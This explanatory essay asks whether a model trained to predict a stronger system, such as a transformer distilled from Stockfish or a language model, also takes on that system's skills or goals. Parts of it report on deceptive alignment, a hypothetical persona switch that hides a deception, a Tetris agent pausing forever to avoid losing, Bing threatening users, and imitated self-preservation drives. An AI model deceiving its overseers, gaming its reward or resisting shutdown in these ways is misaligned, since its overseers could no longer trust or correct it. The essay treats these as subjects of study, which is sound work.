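# Whether a model trained to predict a strong system's outputs acquires that system's skills or objectives

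## Training one system to predict another

Engineers often build one machine-learning system, the learner (many papers call it the student), by training it to predict the outputs of another system, the teacher. The teacher may be a large language model, several models whose answers are averaged, or a different kind of program from the learner. Once the learner predicts the teacher well, the question is which of the teacher's other properties it has also acquired.

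Stockfish is a chess program that plays far above any human level. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used it to label positions from ten million games that people had played online, then trained a neural network to predict the labels. The network played no games during training and received no reward for winning. Yet with a few lines of code to turn its predictions into moves, it plays at grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. This raises the question of whether the network has learned to play chess or has only a very good statistical model of Stockfish's labels. Whether it tries to win is a separate question, and the answer may differ.

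### How the teacher chooses a move

A chess engine such as Stockfish searches through possible continuations and evaluates the position at the end of each one as a number. The Stockfish project's FAQ starts with the simplest form of search, minimax, which assumes that each side will pick its own best move. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's possible replies leave White ahead by 0.2 or 3 pawns. After the second, they leave White ahead by 0.5 or 0.6 pawns. Minimax chooses the second move, because Black would answer the first with the reply that leaves White only 0.2 pawns ahead. The engine runs this calculation to a depth of one half-move (a move by one side), then two, then three, for as long as time allows.

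Even at millions of positions a second, plain minimax can in practice search only about eight or ten half-moves ahead, according to the FAQ, and finding a forced checkmate in five moves requires nine. Stockfish therefore drops most branches early and searches doubtful ones less deeply and important ones, such as checks, more deeply. At high depths, version 15.1 follows an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move, while a typical position offers 20 to 40. Because it searches selectively, Stockfish overlooks some short checkmates that plain minimax would have found sooner.

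Stockfish's evaluation is now scaled so that +1.0 means an even chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The score comes from a small neural network. For version 14, the Stockfish team trained this network on billions of positions evaluated by Stockfish and billions more evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine that learned by playing against itself. For version 19, released in September 2026, the team used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a Leela network. So the teacher in the chess case is itself partly a trained model, with a search built around it.

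### The learner and its training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Training usually starts from random weights. For each batch of examples, the training software computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were, then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

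A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences of symbols. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the representation of each symbol using the representations of the others, in proportions that depend on their content. Ruoss and colleagues wrote each chess position as a string of 77 symbols, and their largest transformer had 16 layers and about 270 million weights. The transformer runs those layers once per prediction, so it does the same amount of computation for every position, whereas Stockfish can spend a second or an hour on a hard one. Its designers gave the transformer no component for trying out moves.

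Pretraining is training on a large body of data, usually starting from random weights. Language models are pretrained on text, and the chess network on chess positions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and later methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw them out. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on an existing model, often with the same kind of loss. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a score for the outcome, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring actions more probable. Leela learned chess this way, so winning was directly part of its training signal. The transformer that predicts Stockfish gets information about winning, since many of its labels are estimates of winning chances, but it isn't rewarded for winning.

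### The prediction loss

The usual loss for a predictor is cross-entropy. Take one position, and let p(a) be the probability that the teacher plays move a, and q(a) the probability that the learner gives to that move. When the teacher plays a, the learner's penalty is −ln q(a), which is small if the learner expected the move and large if it did not. Averaged over the teacher's choices, the penalty is

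H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) ln q(a).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(a) ln p(a) splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the teacher's outputs, which measures how variable they are and does not depend on the learner. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to learner, which is never negative and is zero only when the learner's probabilities equal the teacher's.

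Suppose the teacher plays one move 70% of the time and another 30%, and the learner predicts 50/50. The cross-entropy loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Of this, 0.611 nats is the teacher's entropy, which training the learner cannot reduce. The remaining 0.082 is the divergence, which falls to zero when the learner predicts 70/30. A learner that predicts 90/10 favours the right move but has a higher loss (0.765 nats) than the 50/50 learner, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes overconfidence.

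The loss has no term for the quality of a move. If the teacher makes a particular blunder 30% of the time in some position, the best prediction assigns that blunder a probability of 30%. Training averages the loss over the data distribution, which is the probabilities with which inputs and outputs occur in the process that produced the data. Positions of a kind that never occurs there contribute nothing to the loss, so it doesn't constrain the learner's output on them. The loss also compares only outputs, so two networks can reach the same loss through different internal computations, one of which might resemble a search while the other does not.

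In practice, it is hard to tell how much of a measured loss is irreducible. For text, OpenAI concedes in its post that nobody knows the inherent entropy of the data. Stockfish returns nearly the same output every time it is given the same position and settings, so the entropy of its labels is close to zero and almost all of the learner's loss is removable in theory. But each label is the result of a search, and a 16-layer network may be unable to reproduce that result in every position. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes classical measures of information for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the Stockfish label from the position alone, so the label would add no information. The label can still be quite uncertain for a network of fixed size, and a loss that looks like noise may instead reflect too little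 computation.

### What the learner gets to see

Behavioural cloning trains a learner to output the action that the teacher took in each situation, and needs no other information from the teacher. Ruoss and colleagues trained one version of their network this way, to predict Stockfish's best move from 1,968 possible move codes. In play, their program picks the legal move with the highest predicted probability.

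The way a teacher's moves are recorded affects what the learner can recover. If a teacher plays one move 70% of the time and another 30%, and the dataset contains the moves it actually played, the learner can recover those probabilities from enough records. If the dataset contains only the teacher's top choice, the second move never appears, however large the dataset grows. A position with two almost equal moves then looks the same as one with a single saving move, because both are recorded with one correct answer. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this lost information explains why the player they trained to copy moves was weaker than the players they trained on evaluations.

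Those other players learned from richer targets, Stockfish's evaluations converted to win percentages. In one version, the network predicts the value of a position, and the program tries each legal move and plays the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest predicted value. In another, the network predicts a value for every legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest. The dataset for this second version held 15.3 billion values, which would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days to compute at 50 milliseconds each. Evaluations also lose information, because the labels put every forced checkmate at 100%, whether it takes three moves or five.

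In both versions, the code outside the network includes an instruction, written by a programmer, to take the best move. If the resulting player seems to be trying to win, that is partly because of this instruction. The cloned player's code, by contrast, contains only the instruction to take the most probable move.

When the teacher outputs probabilities, the learner can train on all of them. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cat to which the teacher assigns 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit. The full set of probabilities (a soft label) captures the resemblance to a fox, which the bare label "cat" (a hard label) omits. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named this kind of training distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer the knowledge of a large model,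 or of several models averaged together, to one small enough to run with little compute. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work on model compression that Buciluă and colleagues published in 2006.

Hinton and colleagues used teachers that gave nearly all the probability to one answer, so the informative probabilities on the other answers were tiny. A network computes a raw score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues first divided the scores by a "temperature" greater than one, which flattens the probabilities and makes the minor differences easier to see. On a test set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's flattened probabilities.

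They then removed every image of a 3 from the data used for the transfer. The learner still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test correctly, after the experimenters corrected a single number that had made it too reluctant to answer "3". Its only information about 3s was the small probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits. Soft labels can evidently carry knowledge about things that never appear in the training inputs. However, the experiment was small and the task easy, and the experimenters used the test set to make the correction, so 98.6% somewhat overstates the learner's accuracy.

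Distillation now covers any training on a teacher's outputs that aims to pass on its abilities, and behavioural cloning can be one form of it. The standard method that Fang and colleagues describe adds a term for divergence from the teacher to an ordinary loss on the true answers. A learner trained this way is not purely a predictor of its teacher, and some of its ability may come from the true answers.

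With language models, the choice of training target often depends on access to the teacher. The strongest models are frequently closed, as *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) notes, so outsiders who want to distil one collect the text it produces and train on that as hard labels. The text may include the intermediate reasoning steps that the teacher writes out before its answer. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes training smaller open models on such reasoning records from leading models as routine. These records give the learner some information about how the teacher reached its answer, much as a log of the lines that Stockfish examined would give more information than its final move. The record may be incomplete, and a learner may not be able to use all of it. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) cites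 several studies in which small models failed to absorb complex reasoning from much stronger teachers.

The source of the training situations also matters. A learner trained only on its teacher's own work never sees the consequences of its own mistakes, and it will soon make some in use. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) presents on-policy distillation as an answer to this mismatch. In this method, the learner produces its own attempts and the teacher supplies a target at every step. The chess data fall between these two cases. The positions come from games between people, so Stockfish labelled many that it would never have reached in its own play, including some that followed human blunders.

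### Skill and objective

Skill here means how well a system performs a task, as measured by results such as games won or puzzles solved. Fidelity means how often the learner's outputs match the teacher's, whether or not those outputs are right. A learner could agree with Stockfish on 39 out of 40 moves and still lose most of its games because of mistakes on the remaining moves.

The usual measure of skill at chess is the Elo rating. It converts a difference in rating into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. A player with a lead of d points should score

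E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 50% for equal ratings and about 91% for a lead of 400. Results also give ratings when the calculation runs backwards. The Stockfish FAQ mentions a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory; the winner's score is 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 60 points. Elo fixes differences and has no natural zero, so ratings from separate pools of opponents do not compare directly. That caution applies to any claim that a learner has reached such-and-such a rating.

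An objective is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, so that the behaviour adapts when reaching the outcome requires different actions. This definition doesn't require consciousness or desire. A thermostat set to 20 degrees meets it in a modest way, because it runs the heating for longer when a window is open and for less time when the sun warms the room. But a thermostat can have something like an objective and very little skill at achieving it. If the heater is weak and the room drops to 14 degrees on a freezing night, the thermostat can only leave the heater on.

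A machine that replays a grandmaster's moves from a recorded win plays superbly as long as the opponent repeats the loser's moves. If the opponent tries something else on move 12, the machine still makes the recorded reply, which may lose a piece or break the rules. Someone who had seen it replay only the original game would have wrongly credited it with great skill and a wish to win. A model trained on billions of positions does much more than replay recorded moves, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But the comparison shows why good moves in familiar positions are weak evidence of an objective. How far objectives can be inferred from behaviour is a harder problem with its own literature.

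Stockfish's objective can easily be changed without affecting its ability to look ahead. Reversing the sign of every score at the end of the search, including those for checkmate, would make it steer towards being checkmated. The players that Ruoss and colleagues built from evaluations can be changed in a similar way. If the program takes the lowest predicted value, it will pick the move the network rates as worst. Nobody built such a setting into the cloned network. If that network has an objective, it came from training and is somewhere in the weights.

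## The view that the learner models only the data distribution

The most modest account of what a learner acquires starts from the loss, which rewards only matching the data's probabilities. On this account, the trained network is a conditional model, which estimates what comes next given what came before. If it were trained on games by players of many strengths, with their ratings in the input, it should predict the moves that a player with the given rating would make, including a beginner's blunders. It would then contain usable models of both beginners and masters without being either, and any aims evident in its moves would be those of the player described in the input.

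### Simulators and the characters they produce

Language models are the usual example, because their training text has millions of authors. *The Persona Selection Model*, written by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) for the AI company Anthropic, describes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what each character believes and wants. Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus, who called such models simulators in 2022.

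janus uses the term "simulation objective" for the target that training on prediction sets. The ideal predictor gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) its true probability, given the text so far. A program can generate text by repeatedly drawing a token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The text then develops according to the rule the model has learned. janus compares this rule to the laws of physics, and calls the people and things that appear in the text simulacra. On this comparison, a simulacrum's wrong answer is not the model's error, just as a student's wrong answer in an exam is not an error in the laws of physics.

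One model can produce two characters with opposing aims in the same scene, and either can vanish when the scene ends. janus infers that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any level of competence up to the model's own. janus also does not think the model is itself an agent that wants to predict accurately. Such an agent would have reason to steer towards text that is easy to predict, or to resist shutdown, and training on existing text rewards neither. janus claims that the text develops step by step, though the word "simulator" has led some readers to imagine a network that re-enacts the world internally.

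janus made the account conditional on the network having learned to predict and nothing else, and left open what happens when every training example comes from one agent optimised for a reward. The chess case is close to this. A network trained on one engine's labels has a single character to produce, and that character's moves always serve the same end. A language model has to keep its characters' aims separate from the machinery that produces them, because the next document may need different ones. Nothing in Stockfish's labels requires that separation.

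### The argument that pretraining cannot select for outside goals

The simulator account describes an ideal predictor. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that pretraining is unlikely to produce a model with further goals. Wheaton's main subject is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only so it can pursue a different goal later.

The argument begins with the fact that training scores each prediction separately. The text already exists, so the model's prediction for one word does not change the next word or affect the score for predicting it. Predicting one word badly for the sake of a later one therefore doesn't improve the model's score. A goal about anything beyond the next word would interfere with accurate prediction and, on average, raise the loss. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss,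 should weaken such a goal as soon as it begins to form.

Wheaton then considers a possible exception, in which a model with a distant goal predicts well on purpose so that the goal survives training. This works only if the goal extends beyond the end of training and the model knows that it is in training. Gradient descent works by small steps, and a slight increase in either the goal's reach or the model's knowledge is no use without the other, so Wheaton concludes that neither should grow. At most, Wheaton thinks, a pretrained model would have an extremely short-sighted goal, such as predicting the next token.

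Evan Hubinger, a researcher on deceptive alignment, gives a different reason for a similar conclusion. In *Doesn't deceptive alignment require long-term goals?*, DavidW quotes Hubinger's view that prediction is such a simple objective that training might instil it directly, without first instilling an imperfect substitute. Hubinger adds that this is "not fully clear".

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make part of the argument mathematical. They want to build a powerful predictor without goals of its own, which they call Scientist AI, and they require its training to be "consequence-invariant". Suppose that two future events are equally likely given everything known so far, such as heads and tails on a coin that nobody has tossed. Let σ be the operation that swaps them, and J(Q) the training objective's value for a predictor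 Q. The objective is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every swap of this kind. An objective that favoured predictors whose release made heads more likely would fail the test, because swapping the labels would reverse its preference.

Ordinary pretraining on a fixed dataset meets the intent of the condition, as long as developers also choose between versions of the model by their loss on that data and ignore the effects of releasing them. *AI Safety* (2026), a restatement from September, says that Scientist AI differs from current frontier models in not being rewarded for such effects.

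### Where the premises hold

If the dataset is fixed, as it was for the networks Ruoss and colleagues trained, a model's outputs do not affect its later training data. In on-policy distillation, the learner trains on its own attempts, so its early choices change the situations it meets next. Training can reward it for steering towards easy situations only if the gradient accounts for how early choices affect later situations.

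Most language models in public use have also had further training that rewards preferred responses. Marks and colleagues looked for signs of this training's effects with a text in which a coin toss decides which of two tasks someone offers a model. The text stops just before the result. One task was among those Anthropic's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the other was among its least preferred. A pure predictor should give heads and tails roughly equal chances. In one example, Claude supplied the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over 50 variants of the text, the pretrained model from which Anthropic built Claude typically gave the result that led to the preferred task a probability near 50%.

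This result fits the view that pretraining alone produces a neutral predictor, but the test covered only the finished assistant's preferences. A pretrained model with different aims might also have shown no tilt toward them. Marks and colleagues remain unsure how far the simulator account extends to finished assistants. The possibilities range from a network that is like an operating system, where all the aims belong to the characters it runs, to an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons.

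They also describe an intermediate case. Suppose a network can produce two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would be deceptive although neither character had lied, and developers who inspected each character's aims would not find the deception.

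Separate scoring hides a connection between predictions. In a transformer, attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones. Let θᵢ be the weights as used at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss at position j. The gradient of the total loss is then the sum of

∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

over all pairs of positions with i ≤ j. The terms in which i is smaller than j adjust the computation at one word so that it helps to predict later words.

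Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured the effect of these terms by training "myopic" networks without them. In an artificial task, the right answer at each step was either the current number or a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. Ordinary networks learned to compute the sine of each number as it arrived, although they didn't need it until later. When the sum was the right answer 30% of the time, their loss was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

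The effect was much smaller for natural language. A network with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while one that could use only the current word reached 5.33. The myopic network therefore achieved about 94% of the reduction in loss that ordinary training gained from earlier text. Most of what helps with the current word seems to help with later words too. But the advantage of ordinary training grew with model size, and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion weights.

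Wheaton's claim that training gives a network no incentive to trade accuracy on one word for accuracy on a later one is therefore too strong. Training can prepare a network to predict the text ahead, but it does not reward the network for changing that text. The lack of such a reward is the part of the premise that matters most for outside goals.

The premise that a goal beyond predicting the next word can only reduce accuracy is harder to defend. If a teacher chooses its outputs to achieve a goal, a learner that represents that goal may predict them where memorised patterns fail. Representing a goal is different from having one, but the gradient cannot separate the two unless they lead to different predictions. It also has no direct tendency to remove a goal that leaves every prediction on the training data unchanged. Wheaton's reasoning covers goals that make predictions worse, but it gives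 no reason to expect training to remove goals that improve predictions or have no effect on them.

Recent statements of the view differ on whether pretraining gives a model goals or drives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for Scientist AI, describes a pretrained language model as not goal-directed, because it does not act to bring about a preferred state of the world. Bengio and colleagues think that pretraining on human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. The two statements are compatible if the drives belong to the characters the model imitates. But a character with such drives can still cause harm when someone lets the model act in the world.

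Bengio and colleagues therefore propose changing the data as well. They would rewrite a sentence claiming X as a record that a particular source asserted X, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether X is true. When a text expresses a goal, the predictor would then have to explain that expression as evidence about the author. The proposal specifies what this conversion must achieve but does not yet include an algorithm for it.

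They also address the possibility that training produces a hidden optimiser by accident. Their theorem bounds the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, before training favours some predictors over others, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue on theoretical grounds that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training does not directly reward such errors. The theorem covers only dangerous predictors, so it does not bound the probability that a chess learner harmlessly acquires the objective of winning.

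### Three meanings of "it only learns the distribution"

The claim that the learner models only the data distribution can be about the training objective, what the weights compute, or behaviour on new inputs. The arguments above support the claim about the training objective. That claim is true by construction for a learner trained only to predict a fixed dataset, but it needs qualifying when the loss also includes correct answers or when reinforcement learning follows.

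A network that models the data distribution may hold in its weights a procedure like the teacher's, and not just statistics of the teacher's outputs, because good predictions may require a procedure. Marks and colleagues point out that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding how to multiply, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that predicting human text is harder than being human. Even a perfect match to the teacher's outputs doesn't show which procedure the network uses. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) note in *Position* that networks with different weights but identical outputs may respond differently to fine-tuning.

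As a claim about new inputs, the phrase suggests that the learner will go on behaving as its training data would lead one to expect. The mathematics guarantees this only for inputs that are common enough in the data. For sequences, the divergence between the data distribution p and the learner q is a weighted sum over contexts:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(context) × KL(p(next | context) ‖ q(next | context)).

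Errors in rare contexts affect the expected loss almost as little as errors in absent ones. If a context occurs once in a billion and the learner's prediction there is wrong by 10 nats, the expected loss rises by only 0.00000001 nats.

Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the networks eight-symbol openings that already broke the second rule. The loss does not constrain how to finish these, yet the networks made the numbers equal in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. They also trained versions with extra data that either encouraged or discouraged this behaviour. All reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed greatly in how often they made the numbers equal.

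The 43.7% therefore came from inductive biases, which are the design of the network and the way training searches for weights. Reizinger and colleagues also prove that a model can have an arbitrarily small divergence from a distribution that supports in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and still lack this ability. The model fails when the prompt is long enough, a context that is rare but possible.

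*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) notes that most theory assumes test data comes from the same distribution as the training data, which is unrealistic for how people use language models. The assumption can also fail in chess, where two learners with the same loss on positions from human games could play quite differently in a composed puzzle that no ordinary game would reach.

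## The view that skill, and perhaps aims, come with prediction

The training loss does not constrain how a network arrives at its predictions, but some predictions may be impossible without real skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, who both write about the risks of AI, agree that training on prediction can therefore create skill. But Yudkowsky expects a skilled predictor to think quite unlike the people it predicts, while Byrnes expects the learner to take on its source's habits and desires along with the skills.

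### Predicting a process can be harder than carrying it out

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model trained on human text could become more capable than the people who wrote it, because the loss keeps rewarding improvement after the model has matched their ability. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author can pick 53 and 61, multiply them, and write "3233, 53, 61". A model that reads from left to right sees 3233 first and has to factor it to predict the 53. When the primes are large, factoring the product is far harder than multiplying them, and Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage it.

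The difficulty comes entirely from the order. Let p be the smaller prime, q the larger and N their product. The total entropy is the same whichever comes first:

H(p) + H(q | p) + H(N | p, q) = H(N) + H(p | N) + H(q | N, p).

The last term on the left is zero because the factors determine the product, and the last two on the right are zero because the product determines the factors. A predictor with unlimited computing power would therefore have the same total loss in both directions, but real networks do not. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) describes models trained on such lists in each direction. Their loss was above the theoretical limit by about 4.55 nats on multiplication and 8.43 on factoring. The researchers expect larger models to learn multiplication long before they could memorise the pairs, and factoring to remain very hard. So the prediction task can require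 more ability than the author has, as Yudkowsky argued, but a model does not acquire that ability just because the task requires it.

Yudkowsky gave other examples that depend less on order. Authors spend hours on text that a model must predict with a fixed number of layers per token. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a good deal of knowledge, even though making the mistake takes no skill.

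Stockfish computes its evaluation from the position, so a model that predicts the evaluation from the position doesn't have to reverse a computation, as it would in factoring. The task is hard because the model has a fixed amount of computation, which also makes it hard to predict text that an author spent hours on.

### A hard task is not a task achieved

Several people replied to Yudkowsky that the difficulty of a task reveals little about a system that performs it imperfectly. One of them imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that, and the game's difficulty is no reason to call the program brilliant. Another commenter pointed out that people also predict what they will see and hear, a task that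 likewise has no upper limit, and that what matters is how a system uses its limited resources. The most efficient way to predict someone's systematic errors may be to imitate the process that causes them. Yudkowsky answered that his essay was meant only to rebut the claim that training on human text cannot lead to abilities beyond those of humans.

Measurements of human performance support part of each side's case. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages of web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and even a model with 125 million weights beat every participant. Some of the gap may reflect the odd way models divide text, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. But practice did not help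 much. Seven people who each made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

People are bad at prediction, which is evidently a different task from writing. The models that beat them at it were, at the time, worse than people at answering questions and writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have predicted better because of their wider general knowledge, and warns that a good next-token predictor may still plan poorly.

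The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a human, but asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. The loss does not settle this question. Christiano proposed asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict the written reasoning of a person trying to work out the ending. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps copied from people, which lead to right answers for the same reasons that they do in people. Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. In the limit, a model would have little use for the human steps, but Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before then.

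*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* offers some support for the second route. It cites research arguing that some otherwise unlearnable multi-step tasks become learnable when the training text spells out each step. The chess model's training data contained only Stockfish's conclusions, without the steps behind them. If the model reasons about future moves at all, it must have learned to do so as a way of predicting the labels.

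### What "next-token predictor" describes

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that "next-token predictor", a phrase often used to dismiss language models, describes the process that shaped a model and not the thinking that resulted. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but someone solving an equation is not thinking about either. Evolution also gave the brain ways of learning. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the main one is to predict the next sensory input and adjust when the prediction fails. A child may learn addition partly by predicting the word a teacher will say after "three plus three is", and the child is then able to add.

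As an example of a network's inner workings, Alexander cites Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The network represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is next-token prediction, but the network does it by something like measurement rather than by looking up which tokens usually come before a line break.

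Alexander's argument shows that a model trained to predict doesn't necessarily have "only statistics", but it gives no reason to expect any particular procedure or aim in a given network. The comparison with evolution suggests that a model trained to predict Stockfish might develop tendencies that match neither accurate prediction nor Stockfish's objective, much as a monk can use a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction to keep a vow of celibacy. The comparison is weaker for aims than for skills, because evolution selects on the outcome of a whole life and so can favor lasting drives, whereas pretraining on fixed data scores every prediction separately.

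### The actress who predicts drunks

Yudkowsky thinks a predictor's inner workings will differ greatly from those of its sources. He argues that predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person, so it would be surprising if the best solution were to think as people do. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, applies this argument to feelings and motives. Its example is an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a bar as an individual. She does not get drunk by learning this, and her predictions would be worse if she did, because she might confuse one drunk with another. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober.

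Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that people predict anger in others partly by feeling a little of it themselves, but say this works because all humans have similar brains, so one brain can serve as a model of another. A language model starts from random weights and has no such shortcut. They conclude that a model trained only on the kindest things people have written might speak beautifully, but the kindness "wouldn't be real". They present this as the default expectation, which a further argument about how the inner workings come to resemble the outward behaviour could overturn.

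The example works because drunkenness impairs prediction and because the actress must distinguish many people. Neither is true of a learner with one highly competent teacher. A tendency to look for winning moves would not interfere with predicting Stockfish, and the learner has no second player to confuse Stockfish with. The argument from random weights still applies, since nothing in an untrained transformer resembles a chess engine, but it is about the model before training, so it can't establish what the model becomes.

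### Skills and desires from the same source

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes begins by asking why a system outputs something that forms part of a skilful plan. Random outputs would almost never fit such a plan, so there must be an explanation. For current language models, Byrnes says the answer is 99% "because a human would output this in similar circumstances". Byrnes expects these models to be replaced by AI that learns much as a brain does. Such a system would produce the output because it wants to carry out the plan, and it would want to because of past and present rewards.

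The mechanism behind the first answer is specific to pretraining. When the next letter in the training text is "a", the loss makes the model more likely to predict "a" in that context. The program that runs the model uses its predictions as outputs, so the model also becomes more likely to write "a". Human brains have no such direct route from observation to behaviour. Predicting another person's words involves expected sounds, whereas speaking involves commands to the muscles of the throat and mouth. Unlike a pretrained model, people imitate others when they want to, and the same hobby may look attractive in someone they admire and foolish in someone they despise.

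Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky overlooks this and is thinking of human prediction, in which a person expects something and separately decides what to do. An actress, for example, has her own reasons for going on stage. A pretrained network has no separate step at which a motive could affect whether it acts on the prediction. Byrnes concludes that most of a language model's competence comes from people, and that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" because they underlie the behaviour the model has learned.

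To show how much of the competence comes from pretraining, Byrnes offers some made-up numbers for the chance that a model will produce a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

| Stage of training | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check | 30% |

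On these figures, pretraining multiplies the chance of success by 10⁴⁷, or about 156 doublings, and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300, or about eight doublings. Pretraining therefore accounts for 95% of the doublings. Counting doublings favours Byrnes's conclusion, because much of the improvement from pretraining consists of learning to write mathematical prose at all, which is as necessary for a bad proof as for a good one. The rise from 0.1% to 30% may matter most to someone who wants a proof. Byrnes warned that the pattern could change as developers do more of the last kind of training, but in February 2026 still attributed language models' abilities almost entirely to pretraining.

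Byrnes also acknowledges that the training text is not a faithful record of human behaviour, since it includes fiction and dumps of raw data. A model also does not always generalise as a person would. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for example, once threatened its users with death.

Byrnes calls the other source of competence consequentialism, in which a system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes claims that consequentialism and imitation are the only two methods known to produce impressive results. Reinforcement learning and planning programs are consequentialist, and they are ruthless by default, meaning they use any means that raises their score. One program that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. Training that punishes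 lies may teach a system to avoid getting caught.

Such a system can learn from observing people without becoming like them. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream and perhaps that he likes it. It won't want to queue itself unless it already has some use for ice cream. A learner trained by imitation, by contrast, becomes more likely to queue in the same situation. Byrnes therefore expects imitators of humans to be mostly free of ruthlessness, because most of the humans they imitate are not ruthless.

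### What a network represents about its source

Both sides make claims about desires inside a network, and simple experiments can test part of them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagines an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both sets, including any contradictions. Each article has a single author, whom the text does not identify. An ideal predictor of the next statement would combine a guess about the author with a model of what each author writes:

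p(next | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next | author, text).

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long. Of the articles it generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author. A linear formula applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. That is about the best possible if each token is one statement and the two sets of beliefs are equally large and do not overlap. In that case, an O author's first five statements all come from the same set one time in 16, which makes them indistinguishable from an A or B author's, so the maximum accuracy is (1 + 1 + 15/16) / 3, or 97.9%.

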